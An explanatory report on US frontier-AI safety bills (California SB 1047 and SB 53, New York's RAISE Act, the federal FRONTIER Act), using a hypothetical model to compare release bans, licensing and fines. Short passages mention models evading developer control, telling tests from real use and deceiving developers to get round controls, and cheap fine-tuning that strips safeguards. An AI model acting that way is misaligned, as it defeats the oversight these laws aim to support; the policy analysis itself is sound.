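# Laws that would stop AI developers releasing dangerous models and fine them for harm: the US proposals and the dispute over timing

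## What these rules would do and whom they would cover

Since 2023, lawmakers in Congress and several US states have proposed safety rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models. The strictest proposals would forbid companies from releasing models that are too dangerous, or make them wait for official approval. Milder ones let companies decide whether to release a model but require them to publish their safety plans, usually with fines for violations. By September 2026, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

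Federal testing before release is still voluntary. Developers can submit a new model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Most cooperate, but Sexton (2026) points out in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that a company can withdraw at any time. Sexton also considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic testing.

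### How companies build and release a frontier model

The rules concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable yet built. The group changes as better models appear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, while Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build such models.

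The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build an AI model. They first collect and clean a vast amount of text and other data. In pre-training, the model processes this data on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Each time it makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. Post-training then refines the model, partly by rewarding wanted answers and penalising unwanted ones. Finally, the developer builds a product around the model, often with filters that block harmful requests. A leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

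While building a model, developers run capability evaluations, which test whether it can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon or break into a computer system.

Suppose a hypothetical company called Northmoor has trained a model, Tamarack, using 3 × 10^26 calculations. The company's evaluations suggest that Tamarack can find flaws in hospital software and write programs to exploit them. Northmoor earned $800 million last year, has spent $4 billion on AI over three years, and wants to release Tamarack in the spring.

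It could do so through its own servers. Customers would send requests and receive answers over the internet, while the weights stayed on Northmoor's computers. The company could watch for abuse, close accounts, tighten its filters or switch the model off. Anthropic had to switch models off on 12 June 2026, when it received a federal directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that it was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer.

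Northmoor could instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which would make Tamarack an "open-weight" model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company cannot undo this step, though it can open a closed model later. Hosting sites can take the file down, which stops casual users but does not affect copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot force anyone to install a repair. People with bad intentions can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and one person who manages this can share the altered version with everyone else.

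This worry has limits. Tse and colleagues think the misuse risk from the largest models lies mainly with well-resourced attackers, because those models need so much computing power. Open weights also bring real benefits. Outside researchers can examine the model, a hospital can run it without sending patient data to another company, and developers with little money can adapt it to languages that the big companies neglect. But a regulator that changes its mind after release has far fewer options.

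In law, releasing a model usually means making it available to a third party. *California SB 53* (2025) calls this "deploying" and excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. So Northmoor could let outside testers evaluate Tamarack without releasing it.

### Which models, and what kind of danger

Each proposal has to specify which models it covers, what counts as dangerous, who decides, whether the decision comes before or after release, and what the developer pays.

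The rules usually cover models trained with more than a set number of calculations, called a compute threshold. The common figure is 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros, and the count normally includes later fine-tuning. Tamarack is well over that threshold. Much of the threshold's appeal is that developers can work out the number before training begins, but it is only an indirect measure of danger. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a stronger one ("distillation"), which passes on many of its abilities cheaply. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and left that problem to future legislation.

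Most bills include a size test so that the heavier duties fall on rich companies. SB 53 sets its threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, which Northmoor meets. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, has two tiers. Northmoor would fall in the lower one, for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. It would not reach the upper tier, which starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

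Lawmakers are targeting catastrophic risk, called "critical harm" in some bills. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both define it as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The single-incident requirement narrows the law considerably, since ten thousand small frauds would not count. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), notes that one earlier federal draft did not include this requirement. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere. Their definitions do not cover job losses or unhealthy attachment to chatbots, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also discusses.

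Three kinds of event can meet the definition. One is a model helping someone make or release a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Current models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. Making a weapon takes more than instructions, though, and experts find it hard to judge how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds people back.

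The evidence is firmest for cyberattacks. In one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. California's SB 53 covers a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, whereas the federal FRONTIER Act also covers help in developing a "cyber weapon". If a criminal gang directed Tamarack at every step of an attack, the FRONTIER Act's definition would seem to fit much better than SB 53's.

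The remaining case is loss of human control, in which a model evades its developer or user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence ends in December 2025, concludes that AI systems of that time lacked the abilities to cause a serious loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. By late summer 2026, the Center for American Progress was citing numerous recent incidents of "rogue model hacking".

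Sexton wants compulsory vetting and calls the catastrophic effects theoretical, but says the capabilities are real, especially in cyber. Opponents of strict rules argue that harms on this scale are years or decades away, if they ever come, and that rules written now would be based on guesswork and hold back useful products.

### Four tools that people often confuse

A single bill may contain several of the following tools, which is one reason debates about "banning" or "licensing" AI become confused. The tools differ in who sets the standard and what happens if nobody acts.

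The mildest rule is a duty to publish a safety framework, a developer's written plan for testing its models, limiting their risks and deciding whether to release them. Under SB 53, Northmoor would have to write, publish and follow such a plan, and summarise Tamarack's risk assessments no later than the day of release. But Northmoor would choose the thresholds. If its plan barred the release of any model able to attack hospitals, releasing Tamarack would violate the plan and therefore break the law. If the plan required only filters and monitoring for such a model, Northmoor could sell Tamarack with those in place. The public would at least know what the plan was, and Northmoor could not lawfully mislead anyone about whether it was following it.

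Under a release ban, the law, not the company, sets the test of danger, and the developer must not release a model that fails it. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited release "if there is an unreasonable risk" of the model causing or materially enabling critical harm. Northmoor would not need permission to release its model under a rule like this. It would look at the hospital results and judge whether the remaining risk was unreasonable, and the state could take it to court if it judged badly.

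Under licensing, Tamarack stays off the market until an authority approves it. This differs most clearly from a ban when nobody is sure how dangerous the model is. A ban lets Northmoor decide for itself whether the evidence allows a release, while under licensing an unresolved doubt or a backlog is enough to block the release. The authority might be CAISI or a licensed private auditor, called an independent verification organization (IVO). Sexton admits that both have drawbacks. Government agencies can take years to decide on products that ship every few months, and a White House could abuse the power to refuse. Auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit and could end up approving models without real scrutiny.

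A law that made Northmoor submit Tamarack to CAISI for testing, but allowed release whatever CAISI found, would not create a licence, because nobody could block the release. Officials can also have the power to block a release in practice, without a statute. The Center for American Progress calls this "de facto licensing" and gives the example of GPT-5.6. In June 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI first released the model only to a small group of partners, and it released it broadly after officials had agreed.

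Under an emergency-order system, Northmoor could release Tamarack by default, but an official could suspend or restrict the model on finding that it poses an imminent danger. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains that the Act would give this power to the Secretary of Commerce. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and the company could challenge either in court. The power would cover models still in development, so an official who learned of the hospital tests early enough could act before release, but no one would be required to examine the model at that stage.

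How well such an order works depends heavily on how the model is released. If Tamarack runs on Northmoor's servers, an order in the third week ends public access almost at once. But if Northmoor published the weights on the first day, the order binds only Northmoor, and every downloaded copy can keep running. An order that comes after release may therefore do almost nothing to restrict access to an open-weight model. This seems to be the best argument for a ban or a licence over an emergency power, at least for models whose makers intend to publish the weights.

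### Fines and compensation

A civil penalty is a fine paid to the government for breaking a rule. It requires neither a criminal conviction nor harm to anyone. If Northmoor failed to publish its framework, California's Attorney General could seek a penalty under SB 53 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025), even if Tamarack had never hurt anyone.

Liability is a duty to compensate people who were harmed. Suppose that an attacker uses Tamarack to shut down a hospital's computers and the hospital sues Northmoor. Under ordinary negligence law, the hospital would have to show, roughly, that Northmoor failed to take reasonable care and that this led to a foreseeable loss. Under strict liability, Northmoor would have to pay however careful it had been. A company can owe a large penalty even if nobody was harmed, and it can owe damages despite having obeyed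 every safety rule. Open weights make liability harder to assign, because it is unclear who should answer for harm once a stranger has modified the model.

### How a bill becomes law

In California, both houses of the legislature must pass a bill, and the governor then signs or vetoes it. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto. SB 1047 passed the legislature, but the governor vetoed it. He signed its milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

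A member of Congress introduces a bill in the House or the Senate, and it goes to one or more committees, where most bills stop. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A "discussion draft", which members circulate to gather comments, has not yet been introduced.

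A president can also act under existing laws, without a new statute. An executive order of 2 June 2026 expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, an existing power to restrict what may go to foreigners, against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

The AI bills deliberately use preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This provision is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and would leave generally applicable laws alone. Northmoor would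 have one set of reporting duties instead of several, but a state that found the federal duties too weak could not add to them.

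## California's SB 1047: the release ban that was vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The Assembly passed it that August by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, according to two press releases from his office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill is still worth studying because the legislature wrote a full release ban and then had to defend it against determined opponents.

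### The models and harms it covered

The final text covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 calculations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Tamarack, trained with 3 × 10^26 calculations, would have met both tests if the computing power cost Northmoor slightly over $100 million. The text also covered some models made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. The fine-tuning had to use at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and cost more than $10 million.

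No known model was that large when the bill was before the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the threshold. The committee also accepted that the threshold could become outdated, because smaller models might become dangerous or models above it might turn out to be harmless. The state's Government Operations Agency would therefore have updated the calculation thresholds every year from 2027. It could not have changed the $100 million figure, which would have risen only with inflation.

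"Critical harm" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from conduct by a poorly supervised model that would be a crime if a person did it. A catch-all clause added other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill did not define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide how many victims were enough.

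The bill also covered attacks directed by people. If a gang used Tamarack's precise instructions to shut down hospitals across California, the attack could have qualified.

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Nathan Calvin wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a model that pieced together a bioweapon recipe from obscure virology papers would still be covered, because an ordinary reader could not do the same. Calvin was policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

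### What a developer had to do

Northmoor's duties would have begun before it trained Tamarack. The bill would have required it to protect the model against theft and tampering, including by sophisticated attackers. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework, and publish it with any sensitive passages removed. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for critical harm, how it would allow for later changes to the model, and when it would shut the model down. Senior staff had to make sure the company followed it.

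Northmoor also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training and switching off every copy of Tamarack that the company controlled. Before doing so, it had to consider whether a sudden stop would disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a hospital network that relied on the model.

Before release, the company had to assess whether Tamarack could cause or materially enable a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

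The ban also covered the company's own use of its model. Northmoor could have kept training and testing a dangerous Tamarack, but it could not have used the model to write the company's software. A ban on release alone would have left a gap, because a model can escape control or reach people who would misuse it without ever going on sale. The rules did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

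The bill gave no figure for how much risk was unreasonable, but it listed what a court should consider in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed it, how both compared with its rivals', and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. A developer could therefore have defended itself partly by showing that it was no worse than its competitors. That is a weak defence if the whole industry is careless, although the bill made none of these factors conclusive.

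The bill would have required a senior officer of the developer to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's release and every year after that. The developer would have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each year whether the developer was meeting its duties, and the developer would have published a redacted version of the audit report.

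A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the Government Operations Agency's thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance. The governor would have appointed five members, including specialists in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and legislative leaders would have appointed the other four. One seat would have gone to someone from the AI industry, though no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. Neither the board nor the auditor would have had the power to approve or reject a model.

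### How the bill changed before it passed

The bill that Wiener introduced, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), centered on a "positive safety determination". Before training a model, the developer would have had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability. A developer that could rule this out would have certified so under penalty of perjury and been exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, it would have had to put safeguards in place before training, and it could not have started while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

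The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, arguing that a developer had to test a model to qualify for the exemption but could not train the model it needed to test until it had qualified. The Chamber overstated the problem, because a company without the exemption could still train a model under the bill's safeguards. But the Assembly committee agreed that asking a company to vouch for a model that did not yet exist made little sense, and it removed the exemption in June.

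The same committee made the bill stricter in other ways. The earlier text required developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model. The committee worried that this meant developers only had to try their best not to, so it substituted a plain prohibition. It also closed a loophole that would have let a developer copy its own model to other machines and claim the copy was exempt.

Another June amendment went much further, requiring developers from 2028 to get a certificate from an accredited private auditor before releasing a covered model. The committee insisted that the bill did not create a state licensing system. That was strictly true, but a required certificate comes very close to a licence. The final text kept the audits but dropped the certificate.

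In August, Wiener accepted more amendments in response to industry criticism. They removed the penalty of perjury and dropped the Frontier Model Division, the new regulator in the original plan. They also changed the required standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", the negligence standard. Calvin explained this change by saying that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm.

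| | As introduced, February 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 calculations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million in computing costs |
| Training a model | Barred while an unreasonable risk remained | Allowed once safeguards were in place |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency, with a board to approve its rules |
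| Fining a developer with no harm or imminent danger | Possible | Not possible for breaches of the safety duties |
| Basis of the largest fine | Cost of developing the model, excluding labour | Cost of the computing power used in training |

### Lawsuits before any harm, and the size of the fines

Under the February text, the Attorney General could seek a fine for any violation, even if no one had been hurt. Courts could issue injunctions or order a model deleted only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

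The final text almost reversed this. The Attorney General could fine a developer for breaking its safety duties only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent risk to public safety. The bill itself no longer set that condition for court orders, but Calvin pointed out that California law already reserves injunctions for acts that threaten irreparable injury.

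Suppose Northmoor had failed to publish its protocol, but Tamarack was doing no damage. The Attorney General could have asked a court to declare that the company was breaking the law, and perhaps to order it to publish, but could not have collected a fine. If Northmoor had instead been about to release Tamarack knowing that the model could disable hospitals, the Attorney General could have sought an injunction before the release. A fine might also have been possible before any attack, if a court agreed that the danger was imminent.

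A court might not call the threat from a dangerous model "imminent" when someone could misuse the model next week, in three years or never. The August amendment therefore weakened the bill most in the situation the bill was written for, where a company has taken an unreasonable risk but no harm has occurred yet.

The bill kept fines for some other offences even when no harm had occurred. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, or face fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones. Auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings and developers who retaliated against whistleblowers would also have faced fines.

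For developers, the largest possible fine depended on what the model's computing power would have cost at average cloud prices:

- for a first violation, up to 10% of that cost;
- for any later violation, up to 30%.

The maximum fine for a model trained with $100 million of computing power would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. These are roughly the lowest maximums for a newly trained model, because the bill covered such models only if their computing power cost more than $100 million. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

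The formula let a court work from market prices without examining a company's accounts, and the ceiling rose automatically as developers trained larger models. But it left out salaries, data and failed experiments. The February version counted all development costs except labour. If Northmoor had spent another $40 million on data and trial runs, that version would have raised the first ceiling from $10 million to $14 million.

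The fines were small compared with the harm the bill was meant to prevent. A $10 million fine is 2% of the $500 million in damage that could make a cyberattack a critical harm, and little more than 1% of Northmoor's annual revenue. A large company could have treated it as a cost of doing business. The Attorney General could also have sought monetary and punitive damages, which would probably have worried a developer more after a disaster.

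### Supporters and opponents

The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet also opposed it.

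Supporters argued that the bill mostly required what responsible companies already claimed to do. The Assembly committee made this point about the risk assessments, and added that they would apply only to developers with at least $100 million to spend on a model's computing power. It also quoted an open letter from current and former OpenAI employees warning that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. If so, a company competing closely with a rival might break a voluntary promise.

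OpenAI argued in a letter that the federal government should set the rules on matters of national security, such as biological and nuclear weapons. It also warned that developers would leave California, Fortune (2024) reported. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the problem but doubted that it would. He also said that leaving California would not help a company, because the bill applied to developers outside the state too.

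The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the country's lead in technology. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, organised a letter whose signatories claimed that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener called this "categorically false", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. He had the stronger argument. The bill at that stage did expose people to perjury charges, but perjury means knowingly lying to the state, not failing to foresee misuse. The August amendments later removed the exposure to perjury charges.

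Wiener also rejected the claim that the bill would create a liability risk where none existed. In an interview with Lawfare, he said that people could already sue AI developers. The bill would, however, have given the state specific duties to enforce and let it act before anyone was injured.

Opposition to the bill crossed party lines. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees AI research, sent Wiener a letter opposing it (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

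### Open weights and modified copies

The hardest argument was over open-weight models. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and many start-ups, complained that a company has little or no control over a model once someone has downloaded it, as Bloomberg Law reported in *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The Chamber of Commerce thought liability should fall on the person who intended the harm.

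Part of this dispute arose because early versions of the bill led some people to believe that every published model would need a built-in kill switch. The June amendments settled this by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controlled. If Northmoor had published Tamarack's weights, it would not have needed a way to disable copies on other people's computers.

The release ban was a bigger obstacle because it also applied to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and some modified ones. Before publishing the weights, Northmoor would have had to consider what other people might do with them, including whether they could remove the safeguards.

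The Assembly committee itself doubted this was possible. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for a copy until someone had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 calculations, nearly a third of the minimum used to train a covered model. Yet fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with far less computation. Leaked figures that the committee considered roughly right suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI's guidance indicated that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens could begin to change how its models behaved.

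Wiener's August amendments made two concessions to open-weight developers. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would not count as a developer and would have no duties under the bill. The original developer would be responsible for a harm only if its model had caused or materially enabled it, and not if an attacker could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch.

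The $10 million threshold also seems to have introduced a drafting error. Read literally, the final definition covered a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, so it excluded a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for $5,000. The ban might still have applied, since a court could find that the original model had materially enabled the harm, and the developer's protocol had to address later modifications. But the bill was least clear about the cheap modifications that almost anyone can afford.

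*Setting the Record Straight*, a reply by the bill's supporters to critics among House Democrats, argued that the bill was designed to protect start-ups and open-source developers. That was fair for people who build on other companies' models. The argument was less convincing for a company that wanted to publish the weights of a dangerous frontier model, because the company could not honestly have counted removable safeguards as protection. The ban would still have let Northmoor publish any model that was safe enough without such safeguards.

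### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted much of Wiener's case. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He objected to how the bill chose its targets.

Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI was developing and could keep pace with it.

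The point about small models was sound, because a specialised biology model that cost $5 million to train would have escaped the bill however dangerous it was. The $100 million test would also have exempted more models as computing became cheaper. If cloud prices had fallen by a tenth before Northmoor began training, Tamarack would have cost less than $100 million and been exempt, with the same abilities. The February version had partly dealt with this by covering models that performed about as well as those above the compute threshold, but the final text left that clause out. Even the February version would have missed a narrow biology model, because its test was general performance.

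However, a rule based on how AI is used would not have solved the problem of the harms listed in SB 1047. Newsom did not draft an alternative, but his complaint points towards a law with stricter duties for AI used in places such as hospitals, banks and power stations.

Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask a general-purpose chatbot at home. In that setting the chatbot makes no critical decision and holds no sensitive data, so the stricter rules would not apply. In a cyberattack on a power grid, the critical infrastructure is only the target. A use-based rule would mainly regulate the AI that the power company installs, but the attacker runs the model somewhere else. Banning the malicious use itself is unlikely to deter people planning mass murder or sabotage, because they are already breaking the law.

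A use-based rule would work better against a model that acts with little supervision. If a bank let an AI agent move money, for example, the law could require human approval for large transfers. Such a rule would also help if a hospital's own system failed and harmed patients, which SB 1047 would usually not have covered because the damage was too small. But for most of the catastrophes SB 1047 listed, the danger comes from what the model can do for anyone with access to it. Testing directly for dangerous capabilities would better address Newsom's worry about small models, although somebody would still have to decide which of the many small models to test.

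His complaint about basic tasks is weaker for the same reason. A model that drafts one customer's emails may help another attack a hospital, and the developer releases both abilities together.

The bill was also less rigid than Newsom suggested. The state would have revised its compute thresholds and guidance every year, and the guidance had to be consistent with that of the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body whose evidence-based work he praised in his veto message. But the state could not change the rule that only very expensive models counted, so his criticism holds on that point. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and in 2025 California enacted SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described the law as narrower than SB 1047 and focused on transparency.

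## State laws that kept the reporting duties and dropped the ban

After his veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group published the following June, proposed a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would choose their own precautions, because they know most about their own models, but would have to disclose those precautions so that others could check them. California took this approach in SB 53, and New York and Illinois then copied much of SB 53's wording.

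None of the three laws now bans companies from releasing a dangerous model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act included such a ban when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December on condition that the legislature rewrite it.

| | California SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Illinois SB 315 |
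|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million spent on computing power for frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Property damage that counts as catastrophic | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
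| Ban on releasing dangerous models | No | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

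### What a developer has to report

Northmoor, with $800 million in revenue, would have all the duties in all three states. It would have to produce a safety framework, provide a summary of its tests on release day, and send state officials a summary, usually every three months, of the risks from using Tamarack inside the company. The rule against misleading statements does not apply to reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

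A company that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million has lighter duties. It must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses. But the penalty clauses in the final RAISE text (New York State Senate, 2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* name only large developers, so a smaller company that ignored its duties would apparently face no fine under either act.

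The duty to report a "critical safety incident" usually applies only after somebody has been hurt. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts if it causes death or bodily injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If Tamarack broke into another company's database and copied the customer records, Northmoor would probably have nothing to report. If a qualifying incident puts people in imminent danger, all three states cut the reporting deadline to 24 hours.

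### How SB 53 shrank on its way to the governor

By the summer of 2025, SB 53 had no release ban to lose. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July asked developers to explain how they handled catastrophic risks and set no standard for the answer. The bill still got weaker. In September the same committee (2025) listed the changes that the bill's author had made "to address opposition concerns":

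- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue threshold for the main duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- A requirement for independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- The Attorney General lost the power to adjust which developers the law covered. The Department of Technology would instead send the legislature a yearly recommendation.
- Several kinds of incident became reportable only if they actually caused harm.
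- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.

One change, however, made the law stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths in the July version to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in the final text.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee's list fits that account, although the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed the bill after the concessions. Anthropic supported it. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

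For Northmoor, $1 million is less than half a day's revenue. The limit applies to each violation, and FPF notes that the state laws do not clearly stop an attorney general from counting several violations in one day. Even so, a company would have to violate SB 53 ten times to face the fine that SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation involving the cheapest model it covered.

### How New York signed a ban and then repealed it

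Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. Its one-sentence ban, which the National Law Review summarised, used SB 1047's test of an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Northmoor could have violated the ban by releasing Tamarack even if it had kept every promise in its safety plan.

Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that in December 2025 Governor Hochul proposed replacing the whole text of the RAISE Act with SB 53's wording. Under her version, a company would have to publish the results of its safety tests but could still release a model that had failed them. The maximum fine would be $1 million, however many times a company broke the law.

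The legislature's leaders negotiated some of the bill back, but not the ban. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the terms. Companies would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred, rather than within 15 days. Their safety plans would have to describe "in detail" how they handle risks, while California's law requires them to describe only how they "approach" them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services would oversee the law and could write further rules, a power that California's agency lacks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the sponsors also got the $3 million fine for repeat violations, after Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million.

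Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December because of this deal. In New York, such a deal leads to a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes the first after the governor has signed it. Gounardes himself introduced the Senate version on 8 January 2026. It repealed the entire article that the first bill had created, including the ban, and replaced it with a new article. Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

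The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it was signed. Going by those dates, New York may have had a release ban in force for about a week.

An early print of the bill in the New York State Senate would have let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, required a yearly outside audit and protected whistleblowers. The final act contains none of these provisions, though it does not affect remedies under other laws.

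The final act's one prohibition on release bars a large developer from developing, releasing or operating a frontier model in New York, even a harmless one, until it has filed a statement of its addresses, contacts and owners, including major shareholders. The office can fine the developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file. Once Northmoor had filed, it could release a model that it knew could disable hospitals, provided its own framework allowed the release and it described the risk honestly.

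### Why the ban went

Hochul wrote in a memo that the bill would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The complaint has some merit when applied to the ban, which, like SB 1047's, gave no figure for unreasonable risk. But the amendment deleted the ban and let each company set its own limits, instead of making the ban more specific, for example by listing capabilities that a released model must not have.

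Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that lobbyists for AI companies argued that state laws should match so that the industry would know what to expect. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) quotes a similar argument, that two states with similar frameworks would amount to a national standard. Consistency between states is a decent reason to use the same definitions and reporting forms, but a poor reason to cut the fines, because a larger penalty doesn't make a law more work to comply with. Large developers already owed most of these duties in California, so an exact copy of California's law would mainly have let New York's Attorney General punish violations as well.

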